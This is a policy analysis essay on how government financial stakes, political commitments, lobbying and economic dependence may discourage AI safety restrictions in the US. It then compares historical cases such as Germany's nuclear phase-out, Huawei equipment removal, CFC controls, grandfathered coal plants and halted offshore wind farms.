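Even when a government has the legal power to restrict AI and can afford to do so, its leaders may decide that the restriction would hurt them politically. Earlier commitments can make this more likely by giving the treasury a share of AI profits, tying the government's reputation to AI growth, creating groups that lobby against restrictions, and exposing savers and lenders to losses. All of these pressures exist in the United States, but showing that they have changed a decision is much harder, because an official who sides with an AI company may have already agreed with it. The best evidence is therefore a document or statement in which officials give the commitment as a reason.

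### A government that shares in the profits

The US government paid for its $8.9 billion stake in Intel with grants that the company had already won. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warns Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel says its board did negotiate and got better terms.

The government received 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each. Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in ten months and then fell almost 40 percent between June and August 2026, according to *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026), a critical article from the free-market Cato Institute. At six times the purchase price, the stake would have been worth about $53 billion, and a 40 percent fall would have cut that by about $21 billion. The federal government spends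 about $7 trillion a year, so such a loss would hardly affect its budget, and the gains exist only on paper until it sells. The embarrassment of a loss might matter more, because President Trump regularly boasts about Intel's stock gains (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*).

The government's stake in Intel gives it little power to make the company more careful. The government has no board seat, and LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* says it must vote for management's nominees and proposals, with few exceptions. Intel previously had to meet performance milestones to receive its grants, so the government gave up some oversight when it took shares instead. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* makes a reasonable case for public stakes, arguing that they can bring in private capital and reduce dependence on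 Chinese suppliers.

Lincicome cites reports that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Apple to use Intel's factories while Apple was seeking a tariff exemption, which it later received. If the reports are right, officials were using trade policy to help Intel around the time the government acquired its stake in the company. But no public document shows them weakening a safety rule to protect Intel's share price. A limit on AI training might not hurt Intel much, since most training runs on other companies' chips.

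The conflict is more direct at Nvidia, because the government earns money from the exports it restricts. The government got its 15 percent share by lifting an April 2025 ban on sales of the H20 chip to China, and in late 2025 it approved the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent fee. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House members in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent. Huang offered 15 percent and accepted 25, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

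The fee could have become a large source of government income. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, the government's 25% share would be about $3.9 billion. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion.

So far the government has received very little of this money. In July a Commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A month later Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), partly because Beijing had first blocked imports and then allowed only small quantities.

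Huang's testimony shows that officials bargained over money while deciding on an export control, but not that the money persuaded them. Trump also saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States, and Huang had lobbied for access to China, arguing that American industry should compete there. The government still bars Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips from China, although Huang said the company would pay the same fee on Blackwell if asked. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) adds that Washington has tightened controls since mid-November, including on data centers in third countries that Chinese companies use remotely. If so, the revenue share did not prevent a new restriction, though income is easier to give up when it has barely started to arrive.

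A government stake in an AI developer would create a stronger conflict than either deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested one to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. By June 2026, officials were discussing a plan in which companies would voluntarily hand over shares and the public would receive the returns. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. A person familiar with the talks told NOTUS that Anthropic was not part of them.

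Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government with such shares might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules. The timing of OpenAI's offer adds to that concern, because the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Nothing published shows that the offer and the release decision were linked.

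If the public held 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion and a safety restriction cut the company's value by a fifth, the public would lose $10 billion, or about $75 per household. That is small compared with the harm a serious restriction might prevent, but people would see the loss on an account statement and would have no comparable record of the harm avoided.

Some people favor public ownership because it could make AI easier to restrict. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half of the leading AI companies' stock, which would give it control over how they develop the technology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposes stakes and has warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A small stake without voting power is probably the worst of these ownership designs for safety, because it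 gives the government a reason to protect profits but no say in how the company earns them.

### When restriction looks like failure

A government can easily abandon a published strategy, but its leaders may look foolish if they promise to dominate an industry and then slow it down. Trump has tied his record to AI. When he launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he compared the industry to a "beautiful baby" that the country had to help grow, according to Chen. That November, he credited AI investment with helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world.

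The federal effort to stop states from regulating AI is the best evidence that a national goal of AI dominance can influence decisions. Under the Action Plan, agencies are supposed to consider a state's AI rules when they award some federal funds. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. The order's stated purpose is to sustain America's global AI dominance, which explicitly links the pressure on states to the national goal.

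Trump's opposition to AI rules predates the Action Plan. He revoked President Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and the House voted that May for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The plan seems to have turned an existing preference into instructions for agencies, which a later president would have to reverse.

The effort to limit state AI laws also met strong resistance. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the ten-year ban. AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* describes a second failed attempt late that year to add limits on state laws to a defense bill. California passed SB 53 after the Action Plan came out, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after the executive order.

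The strategy also did not stop the federal government from restricting the industry. Less than a year after promising dominance, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and delayed the wide release of OpenAI's. Officials could present these steps as protecting national security, which is also a reason the administration gives for wanting to lead in AI. A restriction justified by national security may be easier to reconcile with such a strategy than one based on doubts about whether anyone should build the technology.

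Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers expected to publish a bill by the end of that year. Instead, they adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The following month, *The Guardian* reported that they had delayed the bill because they feared it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies and wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. In June, the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year while the government prepared a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

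Britain's strategy probably contributed to the delay, since the fear of driving companies away fits its aims. But relations with Washington and a bitter dispute over copyright would have been reasons to wait even without the strategy, and nobody outside the government can say which mattered most. The EU's postponement is even weaker evidence, because the EU blamed late technical standards.

### Who organizes, and on which side?

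In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot to lose often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a restriction would cost five AI companies $10 billion in total, or $2 billion each, and prevent $20 billion of expected harm to 340 million Americans, each company would have a strong reason to fight it. The average person would gain about $59 and might not hear about the proposal.

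AI companies and investors have organized politically. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 to spend on the 2026 elections. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend another $65 million, mainly on state races. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Whether or not Bores won, other legislators could see that sponsoring a safety bill might draw similar opposition.

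There is also some evidence that lobbying weakened New York's RAISE Act. The legislature's version set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation. TechCrunch reported that Governor Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it, and the final maximum was $1 million. The state still passed the law, and it is unclear how much past investment motivated the lobbying, because companies with few sunk costs also dislike large fines.

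Some of the industry's political money supports AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor them. That was much less than the group's opponents raised.

State and local governments that host data centers have their own reasons to protect them. *Derailing Data Centers Harms More than Just AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026) reports that revenue from data centers helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower residents' car taxes. It also quotes Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, who expects the industry to bring his state "prosperity and authority". Jobs are a weaker reason, since a finished data center needs few workers. Under a limit on AI training, Loudoun could still tax the buildings, but it would lose revenue from its tax on computer equipment if owners replaced their chips less often.

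Despite these benefits, voters and governments have recently moved mostly against data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026), who opposes moratoriums, cites a July poll in which 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters did not want an AI data center in their community. New York has paused permits for the largest sites for a year.

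In Texas, heavy investment may even have helped cause a restriction. Developers had asked to connect about 1,800 projects, mostly data centers, to the grid. Together, the projects would draw more than five times the state's record peak demand. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a freeze on data center approvals until the state finished an audit. Many of the projects were speculative, but officials had no quick way to tell which ones.

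Depp makes a fair case against such freezes. Demand for computing remains when one state refuses a data center, so the project may move elsewhere and pay its taxes there. He would rather make data centers pay for the power lines and power plants they need, which would address many complaints about electricity bills but not the objections of people worried about AI itself.

The votes are weaker evidence about safety restrictions than the margins suggest. Places usually hold a vote on data centers because many residents already object to one, and opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and pollution. Some of those voters might see no reason to limit what companies train elsewhere. Olson's theory also helps explain the opponents' success. A planned building gives neighbors a clear, local loss to organize around, as Hill County residents did, whereas a possible AI catastrophe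 threatens everyone rather than one district in particular. Still, the votes show that a rich industry can lose when enough people care, and a campaign for safety rules might draw on some of the same distrust. In a Quinnipiac poll that NOTUS cites, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

### Growth, savings and the federal backstop

Politicians who don't care about AI companies may still worry about a recession. Chen reports that the five largest technology investors put about $342 billion into AI and data centers in 2025. If they had spent all of it in the United States, it would have been roughly 8 percent of US business investment. He also cites economist Jason Furman's calculation that, without investment in data centers and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of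 2025.

That figure can mislead, because growth depends on how fast spending is rising as well as on how large it is. If a kind of investment makes up 4 percent of the economy and rises by 25 percent a year, it adds one percentage point to growth:

0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01

If a restriction kept that investment at its current level, its contribution to growth would fall to zero. If investment dropped by 25 percent, the contribution would be minus one point, a swing of two points. The damage to domestic output would be smaller, because the country imports many of its servers and chips. Furman also pointed out that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the AI boom. Other industries might then have made up perhaps half of the lost growth.

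At least one senior official has used this dependence as an argument. In November 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He warned that a reversal would risk a recession, saying, "We can't afford to go backwards." The administration issued its order against state AI laws less than three weeks later. Sacks had opposed strict AI rules long before those growth figures came out, so they may have given him another argument without changing his mind.

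Many households are exposed to AI companies' share prices through their savings. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the five largest companies made up close to 30 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Most of the five were investing heavily in AI. A pension fund with 60 percent of its money in that index would have about 18 percent of its assets in the five. If their shares fell by a fifth, the fund would lose about 3.6 percent of its value. That loss would be serious but not ruinous, provided the fall did not spread to the rest of the market.

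Debt may be a bigger concern, because lenders expect steady payments and can run into trouble quickly if those stop. Meta raised money for a $27 billion data center in Louisiana, mostly from bond investors, through a venture that is 80 percent owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. Chen notes that lenders often accept AI chips as security, so a restriction that idled data centers could reduce both the borrower's income and the resale value of the chips the lender would seize.

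These risks raise the question of whether taxpayers would rescue the industry. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a public event that the government could "backstop" loans for AI infrastructure, meaning guarantee their repayment. She withdrew the remark within hours. The next day, Sacks promised that there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other developers would replace any that failed. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

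OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other help. In a letter of October 27, it proposed that the government extend a chip-making tax credit to AI data centers, and it pointed to federal loan programs that could speed up power line construction. There is a real difference between these forms of support. A tax credit costs the government money when a company builds, but a later restriction does not raise that cost. A guarantee exposes the government for as long as the loan lasts. Suppose it guaranteed $50 billion of debt, and a restriction raised the chance of default from 5 to 20 percent. If lenders could recover 60 percent of what they were owed, the expected cost to taxpayers would rise by $3 billion:

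$50 billion × 0.15 × 0.4 = $3 billion

A president would then have both a budgetary and a political reason to oppose the restriction. Even without a formal guarantee, investors might not believe a promise to let AI companies fail, because a government in a financial crisis has strong reasons to break it. The promise would be hardest to keep if the government's own safety restriction had set off the crisis. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to rule out a bailout in advance, and NOTUS notes that public shareholdings would arguably make one more likely.

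No published evidence shows that fear for pensions or lenders has stopped a specific AI safety restriction. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models even though the economy was relying heavily on AI spending. That interruption was short, and a long halt to training would be a much harder test of the government's willingness to act despite that reliance.

### Why would a heavily invested company ask for rules?

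Investment does not always turn AI companies and their staff against restrictions. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares or options that a slowdown could make less valuable. However, they were asking for the means to slow down, which requires much less sacrifice than slowing down, and people who sign such letters are not typical of their industry.

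Dario Amodei has gone further, although Anthropic has some of the largest spending commitments in the industry. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, though not a general pause, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading developers, put evaluators inside their offices, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

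Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The economist George Stigler made a well-known version of this argument in 1971, and it fits parts of Amodei's plan. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's sales at their third-quarter rate, but half the sales of a rival with annual sales of $100 million. Established companies also have the experts whom a new regulator would need, so they could write the tests. The waiting period would delay Anthropic's research but let it keep selling its current models, which it must do to pay its computing bills.

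The other reading is that Amodei believes the danger is real and that no company can afford to slow down alone. Suppose two developers would each lose $500 million if both waited 90 days, but a developer that waited alone would lose $3 billion as customers moved to its rival. Both might prefer a law that made them wait together, even if neither would wait voluntarily. Large fixed bills make this problem worse, since a company that owes the same amount every month can't easily survive losing customers. Large financial commitments could therefore make a developer less willing to restrain itself and more willing to accept a rule that also binds its competitors. Anthropic's behavior fits that pattern, because in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

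The details of a law would help distinguish the two readings. A company seeking protection from smaller rivals would want the rules to cover them, but Amodei's proposal is for frontier developers, and the RAISE Act applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also be strange for the largest developers to ask that the government be able to block training if they only wanted an advantage, since they do the most training. But a company can safely ask for strict rules if it doubts that Congress will pass them, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei campaigned.

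Critics who call AI regulation an attempt at regulatory capture can also be right that it risks capture even if its supporters have other motives. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) rejects a central AI regulator partly for reasons of political economy, but he agrees that society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. He would let developers choose among competing private inspectors licensed by the government, and protect developers that meet the standard from some lawsuits when users misuse their models. Competition would keep any one company from controlling the only regulator. Inspectors might also compete by being lenient, so Ball proposes safeguards against that. Chen identifies Ball as the AI Action Plan's main author, so even the person who drafted the government's strategy for AI dominance saw a need to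 oversee the most advanced developers.

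## What happened when other technologies were restricted after heavy investment?

Past restrictions on established industries show how conflicts between new rules and existing investment tend to end. In the five cases below, owners had already spent heavily on German nuclear plants, Chinese telecoms equipment, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, old American coal plants and offshore wind farms when the rules changed. Some of the restrictions held and others collapsed within weeks, and the payments that accompanied them ranged from nothing to billions of dollars.

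### German nuclear power

Germany decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power, but it set no closing date. Each plant received an allowance of electricity it could still generate and had to shut when the allowance ran out. In December 2010 a new government, which wanted nuclear power as a bridge to other sources, raised the allowances enough to keep the plants open 12 years longer on average. Three months later a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. By the end of July 2011 the German parliament had canceled the extra allowances and ordered every plant to close by a fixed date, the last of them at the end of 2022.

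The owners challenged the reversal, and the court treated the two sets of allowances differently. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), parliament could cancel the 2010 allowances without compensating the owners, although the allowances were worth 12 years of output per plant. Parliament had granted them for reasons of energy policy, and the owners had neither done anything to earn them nor had time to adapt their businesses to the plants' longer operating lives.

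The 2002 allowances had stronger protection because owners had received them as a form of compensation for losing an unlimited right to run their plants. Two companies could no longer use up their allowances before the new closing dates, and the state had to make up for that loss. It also had to provide some remedy for owners who had invested in their plants between December 8, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium. Those owners had good reason to believe the government when they invested.

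The court accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German plants. It held that with such a risky technology, parliament could give weight even to an event that only raised public awareness of the risk. If other courts reasoned this way, a legislature could restrict AI after an accident abroad without proving that the same accident could happen at home.

Working out the payment took longer than passing the law. Parliament approved a compensation scheme in 2018, but it never took effect, and in 2020 the court told parliament to try again. The two sides settled in March 2021 for about €2.428 billion. The companies dropped all their legal proceedings and the closing dates did not change, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* lists the shares as €1.425 billion for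 Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON.

The settlement also ended an investor-state arbitration that Vattenfall had started in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so it could bring a claim as a foreign investor, as foreign investors in Spanish solar power did. It claimed €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v Germany II*, and the settlement gave it 30 percent of that. The arbitrators never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. By October 2020 the government had spent about €21.7 million on its defense, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government's nuclear phase-out*. RWE, a German company that couldn't bring a treaty claim, received the same €33.22 per megawatt-hour of lost electricity as Vattenfall. The treaty claim may have pushed the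 government to settle, but it doesn't appear to have increased the compensation.

Almost all of the money was for the 2002 allowances. According to Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes for 2.9b*, the smaller sums paid to EnBW and E.ON, and part of RWE's total, were for investments the companies had made after the 2010 extension. The payments to EnBW and E.ON come to about 5 percent of the settlement. The government broke its most recent and most generous promise before many people had acted on it, so breaking it cost very little.

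Parliament could have avoided some of the larger sum. The court pointed out that a different schedule of closing dates would have let each company use up its 2002 allowances and still ended nuclear power in the same year.

Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, three and a half months late because of an energy crisis. The phase-out held, but it may have been a mistake. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil fuel plants had replaced much of the nuclear output already lost, and that the added pollution was killing about 1,100 more people a year.

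### Huawei and ZTE equipment

Many small American phone companies built their networks with equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, largely because it was cheap. Congress decided that the equipment threatened national security, and a law signed in March 2020 created a program to pay these companies to remove and replace it.

Congress then provided too little money. The approved costs came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), but Congress had set aside only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could at first cover only about 39.5 percent of each company's costs. Some companies told the agency that the shortage was keeping them from starting or finishing the work. Congress did not let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. The agency repaid that loan in September 2026 with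 money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

Progress was much faster once the money arrived. Companies had finished 13 of the 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 (42 percent) by June 15, 2026. Most of the rest had missed a May deadline and received extensions. About 35 percent of the companies that sent updates reported trouble getting equipment, and fewer blamed labor shortages, bad weather or slow permits. According to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026), one company expected to wait up to a year for a part because data center construction had used up the supply. The agency gave that company until March 2027 and most of the others until November 8, 2026.

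Britain gave its mobile operators a long deadline to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks and offered them no money to do it. In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 percent of the part of the country's 5G networks that connects phones to masts. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips that depended on American technology, and British security experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for its products. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced the reversal in July, less than six months after the original decision. Operators had to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

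The seven-year schedule greatly reduced the extra cost of a full ban. BT, one of the largest operators, had estimated that complying with the 35 percent cap would cost £500 million and a full ban about £600 million. After the announcement, it returned to the £500 million estimate because it would replace much of the equipment by 2027 anyway, according to Total Telecom's *BT 2027 deadline for Huawei removal won't increase costs as feared*. Customers still faced a slower 5G rollout. *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*, published by ITPro, reported that the minister responsible had warned of a delay of up to two years. Vodafone's chief network officer, Andrea Donà, later said that Vodafone had scaled back 5G because "we don't get any additional money when these things happen," according to City A.M.'s *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*.

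In 2022 the UK government made its announcement legally binding on 35 operators, with fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. It kept the 2027 deadline but moved two earlier ones back by several months because a few operators might otherwise have had network failures, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). BT missed the later of those two, which required it to remove Huawei equipment from the core of its network by the end of 2023. ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* reported that BT had nearly finished.

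It is hard to know whether Britain will meet the final date. In January, Tarre reported that the work had taken longer than expected (*Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, 2026). In April, the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, said it held no list of operators' breaches because it sends its progress reports to the minister (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

Britain and the United States will each have needed about seven years, even though only the United States offered companies compensation. The comparison isn't quite fair to the American program, which deals with small rural companies that could hardly have paid for new networks themselves, whereas BT could absorb £500 million. Still, the American experience suggests that promising compensation and then underfunding it is a poor way to speed up compliance, because a company that expects more money later has reason to wait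 for it.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam because the chemicals were stable, cheap and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. By the late 1980s, the industry estimated that American equipment using CFCs was worth about $135 billion.

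CFC producers opposed controls for more than a decade. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the research around 1980, because the substitutes would cost more and nobody had to buy them. In 1986 it accepted the need for international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if governments created a market for them. In March 1988, days after a major scientific review confirmed that ozone was disappearing, it promised to stop making CFCs.

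James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from the move away from CFCs. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales, and a ban would move customers to more expensive products in which DuPont was ahead of its rivals. DuPont had the most to gain from selling these replacements, even though it also had the most to lose from a ban on CFCs. The new evidence on ozone surely influenced the company too.

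The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, started with modest steps. Rich countries had to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. Governments tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992, eventually requiring rich countries to stop producing CFCs, with small exceptions, by the end of 1995. Producers could see the general direction from the start, although the restrictions tightened faster than the original treaty had scheduled.

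The Montreal Protocol restricted new production of CFCs but let people keep using existing equipment. They could keep a CFC refrigerator until it wore out, and technicians could refill it with recycled gas. Keeping old equipment became steadily more expensive as supplies shrank and the US government added a tax, which started at $1.37 a pound in 1990. This gave owners a reason to replace their equipment early, so governments didn't have to confiscate it.

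The Montreal Protocol addressed the risk that some countries would keep making CFCs after others stopped. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. Developing countries got until 2010 to phase them out, and a fund financed by rich countries has approved more than $4 billion for their conversion costs, including $150 million for China to close its CFC factories. Countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers, though in 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of one CFC that turned out to come largely from illegal production in eastern China.

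Progress was much slower where substitutes were poor. Rich countries were supposed to give up methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilize soil, by 2005. American strawberry growers said they had nothing as good, and the US government obtained exemptions for them for more than a decade. Hydrofluorocarbons successfully replaced many CFCs without depleting the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

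### Old American coal plants

Congress, by contrast, regulated new coal plants more strictly than existing ones. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new plants, and in 1977 Congress added a demanding permit process called New Source Review. A large new coal boiler now needed a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the smoke and costs between $25 million and $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler. Existing boilers didn't need one unless their owners made major changes to them.

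The exemption, a case of grandfathering, seemed sensible at the time. As Hsu (2006) explains, supporters thought it unfair to change the rules for existing plants and feared that doing so would discourage investment. They also pointed out that building a scrubber into a new plant is cheaper than adding one to an old plant. Legislators expected the problem to end as old plants closed, since they thought a boiler would last about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker thought that most of the 200 plants already more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

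More than 40 percent of the boilers that were active in 1977 were still running in 2018. Nash and Revesz (2007) explain why in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*. The law made new plants expensive but exempted existing ones, so owners kept old plants open longer than they would have with no law at all. The effect is stronger if owners can modernize a plant without losing the exemption. The government spent three decades trying to define which changes would end a plant's exemption, and in 2002 it began to allow many more changes.

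*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect by comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in size, location and state rules. In any given year, an exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to stay in service. Over 30 years, an extra closure rate of 1.5 percent a year would remove more than a third of a group of boilers. Exempt boilers also ran for about 800 more hours a year. Without the exemption, the older boilers' sulfur dioxide emissions in 1998 would have been about a third lower, which the paper estimates would have avoided $65 billion in damage that year.

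Not everyone finds such a clear effect. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that old plants retired more often where the rules for new plants were stricter. Their related study, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found some evidence that owners invested less in old plants when they feared losing their exemption from those rules, but no discernible effect on operating costs. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, doubts that regulating old plants in the 1970s would have worked as well as critics of the exemption suppose. Retirements also depend on fuel prices, electricity demand and state law, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the exemption.

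On balance, the evidence still suggests that the exemption kept many plants open, and Huber (2019) calls it the most notorious example of overgenerous transition relief. The exemption had no end date, so nothing forced Congress to notice that its forecast was wrong. The owners received no payment, but the harm to people who breathed the smoke was probably far greater than the expense of a program to pay for scrubbers.

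### Offshore wind farms

The Trump administration tried to stop offshore wind farms that were already under construction. In April 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Empire Wind, off New York, then lifted the order about a month later after talks with the state's governor. In August it stopped work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80 percent complete. The developers had spent or committed about $5 billion after the same department approved the project in 2023. They said the order was costing them more than $2 million a day and that they would soon lose a specialized installation ship they could not easily replace.

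Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume on September 22, 31 days after the order. In December the department suspended all five large wind farms then under construction along the Atlantic coast, citing classified reports that turbines could interfere with military radar. By early February 2026, judges in several courts had let all five projects resume while the lawsuits continued.

The money the wind developers had already spent helped their case only by making it easier to show irreparable harm. A company that wants a judge to suspend an order before trial has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. Financial loss doesn't usually count, because a court can award damages later. But the developers were suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, which offers no damages, so they might never have recovered their losses. The more they had spent, and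 the closer they were to missing a shipping season or losing their financing, the easier it was to show this harm.

They still had to show that the orders were probably unlawful, and the government's weak explanations made that much easier. It had approved the projects after years of study and then stopped them without clearly explaining what had changed. One judge noted that the December order halted construction even though the radar problem would come from running the turbines. An agency with a good explanation might have won despite the billions at stake.

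The developers won permission to continue but received no payment for the weeks they lost. At $2 million a day, the first stoppage at Revolution Wind would have cost more than $60 million.

### What separated success from delay?

| Case | Promised or already spent | What changed | Who claimed | What was paid | How long it took | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear plants | Running plants, with allowances from 2002 and 2010 | Fixed closing dates in 2011 | Four utilities | €2.43 billion | 10 years to settle, 12 to close | Yes, after a short extension |
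| Huawei and ZTE in the US | Small companies' networks | Removal law in 2020 | Owners of 126 projects | Up to $4.98 billion | At least 7 years | Yes, but late |
| Huawei in Britain | 5G networks, after permission in January 2020 | Removal order in July 2020 | Operators raised their costs | Nothing | 7 years planned | So far, with a missed interim deadline |
| CFCs | About $135 billion of US equipment | Production limits, then a ban | Developing countries sought aid | More than $4 billion to developing countries | 8 years in rich countries | Yes, with some illegal production |
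| Old US coal plants | Running plants | Limits for new plants in the 1970s | Owners won an exemption | Nothing | Over 40 years, with many still open | Only for new plants |
| US offshore wind | Federal approvals and billions in construction | Stop-work orders in 2025 | Developers and states | Nothing | 3 to 6 weeks per order | No |

Good substitutes seem to have mattered most. Phone companies could buy from Ericsson or Nokia, and refrigerator makers had other coolants to replace CFCs within a few years. The treaty that restricted CFCs, with the same members, moved much more slowly on methyl bromide, which was harder to replace. A restriction can also help create a substitute, since DuPont had little reason to develop one for CFCs until a ban seemed likely.

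A dated schedule also helped, as long as governments roughly kept to it. The British deadline let companies remove the equipment as part of their normal replacement cycle. Because the coal exemption had no end date, a transition that would have taken perhaps 20 years took more than 40. Deadlines weren't enough on their own, though, since American phone companies had them from the start and couldn't meet them without money.

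The role of compensation is harder to judge. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and agreed on compensation with the utilities ten years later, so a government can sometimes act before settling the amount. The American phone companies needed the money first because they had to buy new equipment, while the German utilities only had to stop running their reactors.

Having few owners makes a deal easier to negotiate. Four German utilities could sign one agreement, and a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. But as Olson's theory suggests, a few large owners can also organize against a restriction more easily. The CFC producers did so for over a decade, until the largest of them found another product to sell.

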